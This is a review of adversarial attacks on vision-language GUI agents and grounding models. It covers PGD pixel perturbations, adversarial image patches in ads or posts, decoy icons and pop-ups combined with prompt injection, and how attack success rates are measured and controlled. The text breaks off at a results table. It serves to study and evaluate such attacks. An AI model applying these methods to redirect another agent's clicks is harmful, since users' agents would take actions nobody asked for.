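# Adversarial Changes to Screenshots That Mislead Vision-Language Models

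## How a model reads a screenshot and why small changes can mislead it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Such a model can be used to operate a computer. It receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as "save the file", and outputs the place to click; other software then performs the click. A system that carries out whole tasks by reading screenshots and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands is called a GUI agent, after the graphical user interface (GUI) of windows, buttons and icons. People who control part of the screen can change it so that the model chooses the wrong place. Some of these changes are too faint for most users to notice, while others, such as an extra button, are easy to see.

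Earlier agents mostly worked from a page's HTML or its accessibility tree, a compact text description of the interface meant for assistive software. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun et al., 2024) argued for dropping this text because phone and desktop applications often do not expose it, and because it is long yet omits layout, images and icons. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang et al., 2024) added that the text is often faulty, citing a 2024 survey that found accessibility errors on 95.9% of the home pages of the top million websites. A screenshot avoids these problems, but it mixes material from the operating system, the website, its advertisers and any stranger who has posted an image there, and the pixels don't show which source each part came from.

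### From screen to click

When the agent captures a screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels, the image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. That makes about 6.2 million numbers.

The next step is resizing, and here models differ. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba on which much later work builds, adjusts the height and width to multiples of 28, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Rounding to the nearest multiple turns 1920 × 1080 into 1932 × 1092, a barely visible stretch. The model then cuts the picture into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, 10,764 of them in this case. These squares go by the name of image patches. (In the literature on attacks, "patch" on its own usually means something else: a limited region of the screen that the attacker can alter.)

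A neural network called the visual encoder turns each image patch into a list of numbers, called its features. In each of its 32 layers, the encoder updates the features of each image patch using information from other patches. In 28 of the layers, this information comes only from patches within the same window of 112 × 112 pixels; in the other four, it can come from anywhere in the image. A change in one corner of the screen can therefore alter the features of a button in the opposite corner. A small network then merges the features of each group of four neighbouring image patches into one visual token, which has the same form as the tokens that represent pieces of text. The example screen becomes 2,691 visual tokens, each covering 28 × 28 pixels.

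Each visual token covers a large area compared with many interface elements. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of icons of 10 × 10 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 display. Such an icon fills about an eighth of the area behind a single token. The original Qwen-VL was coarser still. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), it shrank every image to 448 × 448 pixels, which would leave the same icon about two pixels wide and four high. Its successor, Qwen2-VL, introduced dynamic resolution, in which a larger image yields more tokens. Later versions kept this approach, but the number of tokens still varies between them. For an image of 896 × 896 pixels, *VTCBench* (2025) gives 1,024 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, which uses image patches of 16 pixels. Anyone who alters the screen has to account for resizing, since the encoder receives only the resized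 copy.

The language model takes the visual tokens and the instruction tokens and writes an answer one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks the most likely one. Some earlier systems added a thousand special tokens to the vocabulary to represent screen positions. Cheng and colleagues' model instead writes coordinates as ordinary text, so that (0.49, 0.40) means a point 49% of the way across the screen and 40% of the way down. A parser extracts the numbers, and the agent clicks at that point.

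GUI grounding is the task of finding the place on a screenshot that a written instruction refers to. *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it a little more broadly, as turning an instruction into an executable action, which also covers typing. Under either definition, the model produces text that is then converted into an action, and small differences in the text can have large effects. For example, if coordinates from 0 to 1000 span a screenshot 1920 pixels wide, changing the hundreds digit of the horizontal coordinate by one moves the click 192 pixels. Some attacks build this effect into their objectives.

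A model can say where to click in one of three forms: a point, which is the simplest; a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the element given by two corners; or the number of a marked element. If the model gives a bounding box, the agent clicks its centre. The numbered form comes from earlier work on images. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, answered questions about parts of an image better when the image was first divided into regions and a label was drawn on each. Agent builders adapted this method to screens. A separate program, the screen parser, finds buttons, icons and text, often with optical character recognition and an element detector, and draws a numbered box around each. The model answers with a number, and ordinary software looks up the location of that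 box.

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes the full chain for agents of this kind. The parser produces both the numbered boxes and a written list of what they contain. The VLM receives the marked and resized screenshot, that list, the user's request, system instructions and a record of earlier steps. It outputs text, typically some reasoning, a plan and the next actions, and programming interfaces convert the actions into mouse and keyboard events. Unlike free coordinates, set-of-marks limits the VLM's choice to elements that the parser has found. It also adds a component that can fail, because if the parser misses or mislabels a button, the VLM starts from a faulty list.

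Other agents split the work between two models. In the design of Gou and colleagues, a general VLM plans the next step and describes in words the element it needs, and a specialised grounding model turns the description into coordinates. Both models receive the altered screenshot, and an error in either one is enough to misplace the click.

### The models under test

Most published attacks on GUI grounding use a handful of open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Cheng and colleagues made SeeClick by training Qwen-VL further on about a million examples, many of them screen elements paired with descriptions. Wu and colleagues trained the OS-Atlas models on more than 13 million interface elements; the version that attackers usually choose, OS-Atlas-Base-7B, started from Qwen2-VL. The first version of UGround, by Gou and colleagues,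 cut large screenshots into slices of 224 pixels and encoded each slice separately, but the later UGround-V1 series also started from Qwen2-VL. When an attack computed on OS-Atlas-Base-7B also works on UGround-V1, or the reverse, their shared ancestor may be part of the reason. UI-TARS is a single model that takes in a screenshot and produces an action.

| Model | What happens to the screenshot | Form of the answer |
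|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | Shrunk to 448 × 448 pixels | Coordinates as fractions of the screen |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | Variable size | Bounding box on a 0–1000 scale |
| UGround-V1-7B | Variable size | Point on a 0–1000 scale |
| UI-TARS | Enters with the instruction and recent steps | Action, with coordinates relative to the screen |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Variable size, sides in multiples of 28 | Point or box in pixels of the input image |
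| Qwen3-VL | Variable size | Point or box on a 0–1000 scale |

Testers can confuse the coordinate conventions in the last two rows. Qwen2.5-VL reports positions in actual pixels, whereas *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a switch to the 0–1000 scale, partly to cope better with varying resolutions. A test harness that applies the wrong convention will record misses on clean and altered screenshots alike.

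Cheng and colleagues built ScreenSpot to compare models on 1,272 instructions covering more than 600 phone, desktop and web screenshots. A prediction is correct if the click falls inside the target element's annotated box. Early scores were low, with 5.2% for the general-purpose model Qwen-VL and 53.4% for SeeClick. Gou and colleagues later reported 86.3% for UGround-V1-7B. Nearly all of these models find icons harder than text. On desktop screens, SeeClick found 72.2% of text elements but 30.0% of icons and widgets. Wu and colleagues later found annotation errors in about 11% of the ScreenSpot samples and released a corrected version, ScreenSpot-V2, which most attack studies now use.

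### Small changes and the budget that limits them

All of these errors occur on ordinary screens. Adversarial research studies errors that someone looks for on purpose. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) worked with image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture. They could change a network's answer almost at will by adding a pattern that people could not see, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. The pattern was not random, and many of the pictures also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training data. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that much simpler linear classifiers have the same weakness, though people often blamed it on deep networks in particular. More than a decade of attacks, defences and theory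 followed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, still describes the same puzzle in its introduction, where two pictures seem identical to the eye but the network labels only one of them correctly.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels computed to make a model make a mistake. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel value may change. Papers usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so they write the budget as a fraction. The most common budget in work on GUI grounding is 16/255, about 6% of the full range, which some papers write as ε = 16.

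A mid-grey pixel has the value 128 for red, green and blue. A budget of 16/255 lets each of these values move anywhere from 112 to 144, so the pixel can become slightly lighter or darker, or pick up a tint, with 35,937 possible colours in all. A white pixel's values are already at the maximum of 255, so they can only fall, to 239 at the lowest. The budget applies to each value separately, so an attacker can use all of it on every pixel at once. It limits how far the values change but not how noticeable the change is. A shift of 16 levels is easier to see on the flat background of a web form than in a photograph of foliage.

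Such small shifts can matter because their effects add up. Imagine a score that is a weighted sum of the 6.2 million numbers in the screenshot, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.00001. No single pixel noticeably affects the score. If an attacker moves each number by 16/255 in whichever direction its weight favours, the score changes by about 3.9. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and changes the score by about 0.0016, roughly 2,500 times less. Real models are far more complicated, but they often respond to small changes somewhat as a weighted sum would. Careful studies therefore include random noise as a control, because an attack that does no better than noise has found nothing specific to the model.

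### Projected gradient descent

To find the helpful direction for every pixel, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), for which Madry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is the usual reference. The attacker first writes down a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants, and then repeats three steps:

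1. Run the model on the current picture and compute, for every pixel value, whether raising it would lower or raise the loss. The list of these slopes is the gradient.
2. Move every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Cut back any value that has moved further than ε from the original or has left the range from 0 to 255.

The update at each step is δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε), where δ is the current perturbation, α is the step size, L is the loss and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A second clip keeps the altered image's pixel values in their valid range.

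A toy example with two pixels shows how these steps work. Pixel A has the value 120 and pixel B the value 250. The model computes 2A − B + 40 and clicks "Save" if the result is positive or "Cancel" if it is negative. On the clean picture the result is 30, so it clicks "Save". The attacker wants it to click "Cancel" and can change each pixel by up to 10 per round, a large step that keeps the example short, within a total budget of 16 per pixel. Lowering A and raising B both reduce the result. After the first round, A is 110 and B is 255, the maximum pixel value. The result is 5, so the model still clicks "Save". In the second round, A can fall only to 104 before reaching the budget limit, and B stays at 255. The result is now 208 − 255 + 40 = −7, and the model clicks "Cancel". In total, pixel A has changed by 16 and pixel B by 5.

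In a real model the slopes change as the picture changes, so the attacker has to recompute them every round. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) and *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) both used 100 rounds with a step of 1/255 and a budget of 16/255. The digits of a coordinate are discrete choices and have no slope, so the attacker calculates the loss from the probabilities behind the digits, which do. The attacker then runs the model normally to check whether the click has moved.

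### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only part of it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, use the visual encoder but not the language model, and alter the screenshot so that the encoder's features for it are as far as possible from those for the original. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, but can compute the perturbation on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one, as early results from Szegedy and colleagues suggest it might. White-box access is realistic for the open models in the table, whose weights are public, but not for a commercial agent with undisclosed weights.

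How much an attacker knows about the model is separate from how much of the screen they control. An attacker who has all the model's weights may still be able to alter only one picture on one website.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model misses the right element, wherever the click lands. A targeted attack must send the click to a place the attacker chose. This is harder because the target covers much less of the screen than the area that counts as a miss. Zhao and colleagues used a target in the top left corner that covered 0.04% of the image, or about 830 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen. If the model's answer contains no readable coordinates, no click follows, and Ran and Zhao count that as a success for an untargeted attack and a failure for a targeted one.

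### Noise, pictures and decoys

Published attacks change the screen in three main ways. One is to add faint noise across the whole screenshot, which fits the account above most directly. This lets the attacker change the most pixels, so it is a good stress test of the model. In practice, though, the attacker must be able to alter the image between the screen and the model, and someone with that access could often do worse things more easily. The noise can also make a model misread words on the screen, such as a price or a name.

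An altered picture, or patch, is more realistic. Aichberger and colleagues observe that an adversary usually controls only a small part of what the agent captures, such as an image uploaded to a social media site, an advertisement or a desktop wallpaper. The perturbation is zero outside that region, and inside it every pixel value must be a whole number within the budget. If the agent uses set-of-marks, the patch must also leave the screen parser's output unchanged, or the rest of the input will no longer match what the attacker planned for.

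A decoy is an ordinary-looking icon, button, pop-up or advertisement that someone adds to the screen to draw the model's click. Making one requires no gradient or knowledge of the model's weights, and no pixel budget applies. Users can see the decoy and might be fooled too, so a tester has to judge whether a careful person would have clicked it rather than whether anyone could notice it.

All three differ from prompt injection, in which text on the screen gives the model written instructions. For example, a banner that tells the agent to abandon its task is an injection, while a large "Continue" button placed beside the real one is a decoy. Injection works through the meaning of the words, so a filter that reads the text may catch it, but faint noise contains no words for the filter to find. A pop-up can combine a decoy with an injection by including both an attractive button and a sentence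 addressed to the agent. If a study reports a high success rate for such pop-ups, readers can't tell from that figure alone which element misled the agent.

### An early case: ad-blockers that look at the page

Attacks on software that analyses the appearance of a rendered web page predate today's GUI agents. Ad-blockers traditionally relied on lists of web addresses and page code, and publishers kept changing their code to evade them. Some developers therefore turned to classifiers that recognise advertisements by appearance. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) tested seven such classifiers and found ways to evade all of them. For the three neural networks that examined individual frames of a page, perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 4/255 were enough to hide every advertisement tested, well below the 16/255 now usual in attacks on GUI grounding.

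Their page-based detector, which searched whole screenshots for advertisements, was the closest to a GUI agent. They trained it themselves, imitating an unreleased project by Adblock Plus, and tested it on two 1920 × 1080 screenshots from each of ten news sites, with 30 advertisements in total. A publisher who laid a single, 99% transparent pattern over the full page evaded the detector every time. An advertising network that could alter only its own advertisements on the BBC's site succeeded in 95% of cases, using one reusable pattern at 4/255. The test set is small, and a detector that marks advertisements is simpler than a model that follows instructions, but the attacks worked under the constraints of a real page, where several parties each control part of the image.

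In an attack from the same work, one Facebook user uploads a perturbed image that makes the ad-blocker misclassify another user's ordinary post as an advertisement and hide it. Tramèr and colleagues considered ad-blocking nearly the worst setting for a visual classifier, because attackers can download the classifier and prepare in advance, while the ad-blocker has to classify content in real time. An agent that runs on published weights and browses pages containing strangers' pictures is not much safer.

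## Defining the attacker, the measure of success and the controls

Testers who run the same attack on the same model can publish quite different success rates, depending on what they let the attacker do, what they count as a success and how many tasks they divide the successes by. They need to settle these points before computing any perturbation, and to include control runs that measure how often the model makes mistakes without the attack.

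### The pixels under the attacker's control

Zhao and colleagues, like Ran and Zhao, give the attacker the most control possible by allowing changes to every pixel of the screenshot, including the taskbar, the browser's toolbar and the windows of other programs. A website's owner controls only the page, and a person who uploads a picture controls only the rectangle in which the site displays it.

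That rectangle can still be large. Aichberger and colleagues tested a desktop background and a social media post, and the altered region filled about one-seventh of the screenshot in each. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed a 700 × 500 pixel image on a web page, which would fill about 17% of a 1920 × 1080 screen. A common ad size, 300 × 250 pixels, would fill less than 4%, so results for the larger regions may not carry over to it. *AgentHijack* also allowed each pixel value to change by about 32/255, twice the usual limit. Its attacker could change fewer pixels than Ran and Zhao's but could change each one more.

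A good description of the attacker also lists what is out of reach. Liu and colleagues' list includes the user's instruction, the system prompt, the model's weights, the software that turns answers into actions and the program that checks the result. The altered image has to reach the model through an ordinary screenshot of a displayed page. If a study omits this list, readers can't tell whether the tester fed the altered image straight to the model, which is much easier than getting it through a screenshot.

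When an attack adds elements to a screenshot, the tester needs rules about what the attacker may add and where. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, pasted ordinary icons onto screenshots. An icon could not cover the correct element beyond a set limit, since hiding a button would prove little, and it could not look too similar to that element, since an exact copy might leave the instruction without a single right answer. However, the icons did not have to stay within the part of the screen that one party controls. One of their strategies puts a near-identical icon on the opposite side of the display, possibly in a different toolbar. An advertiser couldn't do that, so a tester modeling an advertiser has to keep the icons inside the advertising slot.

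### What the attacker knows about the task

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box usually describe how much an attacker knows about the model. The attacker's knowledge of the task also matters, but researchers tend to report less about it. Yang and colleagues call their method black-box because it uses no weights or gradients. Yet the program that chooses the icons receives the exact screenshot, the user's instruction and the location of the correct element. After each attempt, it also receives the location where the model clicked. Someone who buys an advertisement in advance has none of this information.

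Ran and Zhao also compute a new perturbation for every pair of screenshot and instruction. Zhao and colleagues' untargeted attack needs the screenshot but not the instruction, because it targets only the visual encoder. Liu and colleagues come closer to what a stranger on the web could do. They train one image on several screenshots and several wordings of the prompt, freeze it, put it on a page and wait for the agent to visit. But they still train it on the same model and page layout that they attack.

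These differences can matter more than access to the weights, because few people can know both what a user will ask and exactly what will be on the screen at that moment.

### Dividing by the right number

Even for untargeted attacks, where any miss counts, there are several ways to turn a set of misses into an attack success rate (ASR).

Zhao and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the relative fall in accuracy. UGround-V1-7B found 86.81% of elements on clean screenshots, and they report an ASR of 41.32%. The attack therefore cut accuracy from about 87% to about 51%. The ASR is lower than the model's failure rate under attack, which is about 49%.

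ScreenSpot-V2 divides its 1,272 tasks into six groups, by platform and by whether the element is text or an icon. The published averages give each group equal weight, although the groups differ in size. The attack worked least well on mobile text (22.58%), which has 290 tasks, and best on desktop icons (66.04%), which has 140, so equal weighting raises the average. Converted to whole numbers of tasks, the published percentages mean that UGround solved 1,120 before the attack and 698 after it. These counts yield four different figures for the same experiment.

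| Way of counting | Result for UGround |
|---|---|
| Relative fall in accuracy, six groups weighted equally (as published) | 41.3% |
| Relative fall in accuracy, all tasks pooled | 37.7% |
| Absolute fall in accuracy, all tasks pooled | 33.2 percentage points |
| Share of all tasks missed under attack | 45.1% |

A relative measure can also reverse a comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack lowered OS-Atlas-Base-7B's accuracy by about 48 percentage points at high image resolution and about 27 at low resolution. But the ASR was higher at low resolution (63.37%, against 59.00%) because the model was already much weaker there without the attack.

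Ran and Zhao define the ASR differently. They first run the model on clean screenshots and keep only the tasks it solves, which leaves 1,071 for OS-Atlas and 1,123 for UGround. The ASR is the share of these tasks that the model fails under attack, with all platforms pooled. This excludes errors the model would have made anyway, but it also ignores tasks that the model solves only under attack. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, and an attack makes it fail 40 of those but solve 5 others that it had failed. Accuracy drops from 80% to 45%, a relative fall of 44%, while Ran and Zhao's ASR is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

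This may partly explain why Ran and Zhao's repeat of the encoder attack on UGround, with the same budget and number of steps, gave 42.2% rather than the pooled 37.7% from the earlier results. Differences in set-up, such as Ran and Zhao's random starting point, may also account for some of the gap.

Filtering also gives each model a different set of tasks. Yang and colleagues began with 885 tasks that two particular models had solved, then dropped any that the model under attack got wrong on the clean screen. More than 89% of the tasks remained for most models, but only 11%, about 100 tasks, remained for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its ASR of 87% therefore describes a small and unusual sample. The same model scores above 85% on comparable tests elsewhere, so the low share may be due to a fault in the test harness, such as reading coordinates in the wrong convention, rather than a weak model. Testers can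 avoid some of these difficulties by publishing the number of eligible tasks and comparing models on the tasks that all of them solved.

### Choosing a target

The size and position of the target affect the result of a targeted attack. Zhao and colleagues always used the same region in the top left corner, which covers 0.04% of the screen, whereas Ran and Zhao randomly picked another annotated element in the same screenshot that did not overlap the correct one. Only 896 of the 1,272 tasks had such an element. The median target covered 0.798% of the screen, about 20 times the area of the corner region, and the sizes ranged from 0.018% to 52.4%. A click could easily land by accident in a target that fills half the screen.

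On a scale from 0 to 1000, a corner region that covers 0.04% of the screen and has the same proportions runs from 0 to 20 in each direction, so the model would have to write unusually short numbers to hit it. The corner may also contain nothing to click, whereas the agent could press a second element. But a fixed corner makes it easier to compare screens, because the target is always the same.

Neither method selects a target by the harm a click would do. A randomly chosen element could be a "Buy" button or a link to the help page. A real attacker would care which, so a tester who wants to estimate risk should also report results for consequential buttons. It also helps to break results down by target size and distance, as Ran and Zhao do. Their attacks succeeded less often on more distant targets, and target size had no consistent effect. Another useful figure is how often an untargeted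 attack lands on the same target by chance.

### Unreadable answers and repeated attempts

Ran and Zhao count unreadable answers as untargeted successes. This hardly mattered in their own experiments, where only 5 of 13,164 untargeted outputs were unreadable, but it could matter a great deal with another attack. An attack that turned every answer into gibberish would score 100% without causing a single wrong click, and an agent that receives no coordinates might ask the model again. Counting unreadable answers separately lets readers distinguish them from wrong clicks.

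Repeated attempts can raise a success rate considerably. Yang and colleagues allow up to five rounds of three attempts and count a task as broken if any attempt causes a miss. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, their method's success rate rose from 7.03% after one round to 22.24% after five. The rate would rise somewhat even if later attempts were no better than the first. For example, an attempt that works 2% of the time, repeated independently 15 times, succeeds at least once in 26% of cases. The rate after many attempts is relevant to an attacker who can test privately on a copy of the model and use the best result. An attacker who gets one chance on a live page should expect something nearer the rate for a single attempt.

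By contrast, Liu and colleagues ran each of their 120 cases only once on each of five models. Single runs keep the count simple, but agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, and one run can't show how much their behavior varies.

### Separating the attack from ordinary disturbance

A control run changes the screen about as much as the attack does but leaves out whatever is supposed to make the attack work. In Ran and Zhao's random-noise control, every pixel value changes by a random amount of up to 16/255. This control is slightly too weak, because PGD tends to push many values to that limit, while uniform random changes average only half of it. A stricter version would randomly raise or lower every value by the full 16/255.

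Yang and colleagues compared their chosen icons with randomly selected icons in random places. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, random icons caused a miss in about 3% of tasks and the chosen ones in 22%. On GUI-Owl-7B, an open model trained for interfaces, the figures were about 23% and 52%. Nearly half of the apparent success on GUI-Owl-7B could therefore come from clutter. On the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B sample, random icons caused a miss in 82% of tasks and the chosen ones in 87%, so careful selection added very little.

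Yang and colleagues match the two methods only approximately. The results for random icons stop at 15 icons, whereas 15 attempts with up to three icons each could involve 45, so random icons might have done better with the same number of attempts. A further test separates the choice of icon from its position. On UI-TARS-1.5-7B, fully random icons caused misses in 7.6% of tasks, well-chosen icons in random places in 27.4%, and well-chosen icons in chosen places in 33.0%, so most of the effect came from the choice of icon. Yang and colleagues also checked whether the click landed on the added icon, which almost never happened with random icons.

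The natural control for an altered picture is a harmless picture of the same size in the same place. Liu and colleagues used crops from normal web screenshots, which never triggered the attacker's command. Random patches did not reliably trigger it either. They then moved the trained image to eight nearby positions. The model wrote the target text in 11 of 12 cases with the image at its original position and in none of 96 with it at the others. With only 12 cases, the true rate at the original position could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. But the contrast is far too large to be chance, and it rules out the idea that any strange picture would work. It also shows that this attacker has to know exactly where the picture will appear on the screen, which limits the attack in practice.

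### How models cope with ordinary changes

Screens also change without any attacker. People zoom out, websites move their buttons and notifications cover part of a page. If a model fails under these conditions, a tester who alters the screen can mistake the model's sensitivity to ordinary changes for a successful attack.

Zhao and colleagues tested random noise, blur, colour changes and contrast changes. They left out rotation and uneven lighting, which affect photographs but not screenshots. The changes they tested had fairly little effect on accuracy, and the largest drop was 5.27%, for OS-Atlas under blur. Resolution had a much greater effect. When they limited images to about 200,000 pixels, as in SeeClick's 448 × 448 input, accuracy fell from 82.33% to 44.85% for OS-Atlas and from 86.81% to 70.20% for UGround. The OS-Atlas loss of 37 points is comparable to UGround's loss under the encoder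 attack. A valid comparison therefore requires processing clean and altered images at the same resolution.

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) changed web pages and instructions separately to see which caused models' errors. They took 390 tasks from saved web pages and rendered each page in four versions: unchanged, with shuffled buttons and new styling, at 70% zoom, and with smaller text. Each version came with direct instructions, which name the target element, and relational ones, which describe its position, such as the button above "Email". They reviewed the tasks by hand and kept only those in which the target was unambiguous and correctly marked in all four versions.

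All three models tested descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On unchanged pages, relational instructions lowered their accuracy by 27 to 56 percentage points, with the largest drop in UI-TARS-1.5-7B, from 91.0% to 35.0%. An attack study that mixes the two types of instruction, or uses different wording for its clean and attacked runs, could therefore measure the effect of language instead of the effect of the attack.

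The visual changes had milder effects. Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues checked whether such a loss could be due to chance using McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results on the same task. It ignores tasks whose result stayed the same and compares the number that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. Across all models and settings, zooming out made 485 correct predictions wrong and 241 wrong predictions correct, and the loss was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons.

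New styling produced a different pattern. It changed the result of 698 out of 4,680 predictions (14.9%), but it broke 378 and repaired 320, so overall accuracy fell by only about 1.2 points. If an attacker had made these changes and the tester counted only tasks solved on the original page, which is how Ran and Zhao count, 378 failures among about 3,250 initially correct predictions would give an ASR of about 12%. Half of the instructions were relational, which makes predictions less stable, so the figure would be lower for direct instructions alone. Even so, a harmless redesign would look like a modest attack. Studies that filter for clean success particularly need a control because they keep only predictions that can get worse.

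Agents that carry out whole tasks are also sensitive to ordinary disturbances. *AgentHijack* by Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), which is separate from Liu and colleagues' paper of the same title, added nine disturbances to a set of desktop tasks, including pop-ups, overlapping windows and network errors. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.21% of the tasks normally, 10.28% with pop-ups and 11.69% after a change of resolution. The published average of 18.74% includes the undisturbed run; the average for the nine disturbances alone is 18.1%. Because ordinary pop-ups cut this model's success by more than half, a study of malicious pop-ups has to compare them with ordinary ones as well as with a clear screen.

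*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this kind, running seven agents on 207 web and mobile tasks with and without interface noise. Its 42 types of noise fall into four categories: visual, such as low-contrast text; temporal, such as an incoming call; behavioural, where controls respond in unexpected ways; and logical, such as misleading labels. Before the main experiment, people completed a sample of the noisy tasks to confirm that the tasks were still possible. Without such a check, a tester might blame an agent for failing a task that nobody could complete.

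Wu and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as solved if the agent succeeded at least once, a measure called Pass@3. Noise reduced Pass@3 by 13.8% to 78.6% in relative terms, depending on the agent. Visual noise caused an average reduction of 16.0%, less than behavioural (23.1%), logical (26.7%) or temporal noise (35.3%).

OpenManus had the smallest reduction, but it received text from its tools and no screenshots in this experiment, so we can learn little about vision from its result. AppAgent, a phone agent, had the largest reduction, from 40.0% to 8.6%. That result also needs care because there were only 35 mobile tasks, of which AppAgent solved 14 before the drop and 3 after. Among the agents that worked from screenshots alone, Self-Operating Computer dropped from 85.6% to 71.4%, a relative fall of 16.6%.

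Pass@3 can also make noise look less harmful than it is in a single run. If noise cuts an agent's single-run success rate from 50% to 25%, a relative reduction of 50%, its Pass@3 score falls from 87.5% to about 58%, a relative reduction of only 34%. Some of the noise in this benchmark, such as fake search bars and misleading video thumbnails, is close to deception. Those cases are useful comparisons for decoys but poor examples of a neutral interface change.

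### Checklist for a reported attack success rate

1. **Reach:** Which pixels could the attacker change, by how much, and could a real person in that position do the same?
2. **Knowledge:** Did the attacker have the weights, the exact screenshot or the user's instruction in advance?
3. **Denominator:** Is the rate a share of all tasks, a share of tasks solved on the clean screen, or a relative fall in accuracy? How many tasks remained after filtering, and how were groups averaged?
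4. **Success:** Did the click have to miss the correct element or hit a chosen target? If there was a target, how large was it and what would clicking it do?
5. **Unreadable answers:** How many were there, and which side got the credit?
6. **Attempts:** How many times could the attacker try, and did the study report the first attempt or the best one?
7. **Controls:** How often did the model fail with random noise, random icons or a harmless picture, using the same tasks, resolution and number of attempts?
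8. **Uncertainty:** Could a handful of tasks or a second run change the conclusion?

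## Moving a click by perturbing the whole screenshot

When an attacker has the model's weights and may change every pixel of the screenshot by up to 16/255, nearly everyone uses a hundred rounds of PGD to find the changes. The attacker still has to choose the loss that PGD minimizes or maximizes, and this choice strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. On OS-Atlas-Base-7B, with the same screenshots, pixel limit and number of rounds, one loss sends the click to the attacker's chosen element in 13% of cases and another in 45%.

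### Two objectives borrowed from photographs

The first attacks on GUI grounding reused loss functions from work on ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked MiniGPT-v2, a VLM that returns a bounding box for a described object. They tried two ways of making the box wrong, one aimed at the visual encoder and one at the written coordinates. Zhao and colleagues applied both to screenshots, using the first for untargeted attacks and the second for targeted ones.

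The untargeted attack needs only the visual encoder. Write s for the screenshot, δ for the perturbation and f for the encoder, so that f(s) is the list of features the encoder produces. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

‖f(s + δ) − f(s)‖²

while no pixel value changes by more than ε. In words: subtract the clean features from the altered ones, square the differences and add them up. A large total means that the language model receives features quite unlike those of the real screen. The formula contains no instruction, no correct element and no coordinate, so the attacker can't tell in advance where the click will go. There is also a small practical catch. On the unaltered screenshot the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so the slope is zero as well and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker has to start from a small random perturbation.

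The targeted attack needs the whole model. The attacker writes out the answer that the model should give, such as the coordinates of a spot in the top left corner, as a string of tokens t₁ to t_K, and maximises

log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(t_K | t₁, …, t_K−1),

where every probability also depends on the altered screenshot and the instruction. The same sum with its sign reversed is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models. To compute it, the attacker feeds the desired answer into the model and reads off, at each position, the probability of the next token. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It gives the attacker a smooth quantity to work with, but the model's own earlier choices play no part in it. Whether the model would write the same answer unaided is a separate matter, and it turns out to be an important one.

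On photographs, attacking the encoder did more damage than lowering the probability of the correct coordinates. Without an attack, MiniGPT-v2 drew a sufficiently accurate box for about 81% of descriptions, averaged over three collections of images. The encoder attack cut this to 23%, and the other attack cut it to 39%. (Gao and colleagues give 33.90% for the second figure in their text, but the values in their table average 38.90%.) They suggest that damaged features hurt grounding directly, whereas the other attack mostly disturbs the writing of text. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that certain encoders trained to resist attack pass much of their resistance on to the full model, which offers some support for the importance of the encoder. Later attacks on the written coordinates did more damage than the encoder attack,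 which weakens the second half of the explanation.

In their first targeted attack, Gao and colleagues tried to make the model draw a box in the top left corner covering 4% of the photograph, and it did so 62% of the time. They then tried a harder attack, making the model give each object in a photograph another object's box. This worked in 30% of cases, compared with 9% without an attack.

### Results on screenshots

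Zhao and colleagues tested three models on ScreenSpot-V2 at 16/255. They ran OS-Atlas and UGround at both a high resolution and a low one of about 200,000 pixels, which is all that SeeClick accepts. In the table, the untargeted rate is the relative drop in accuracy, and the targeted rate is the share of tasks in which the click landed in the corner region.

| Model, resolution | Mobile: text / icons | Desktop: text / icons | Web: text / icons | Untargeted average | Targeted average |
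|---|---|---|---|---|---|
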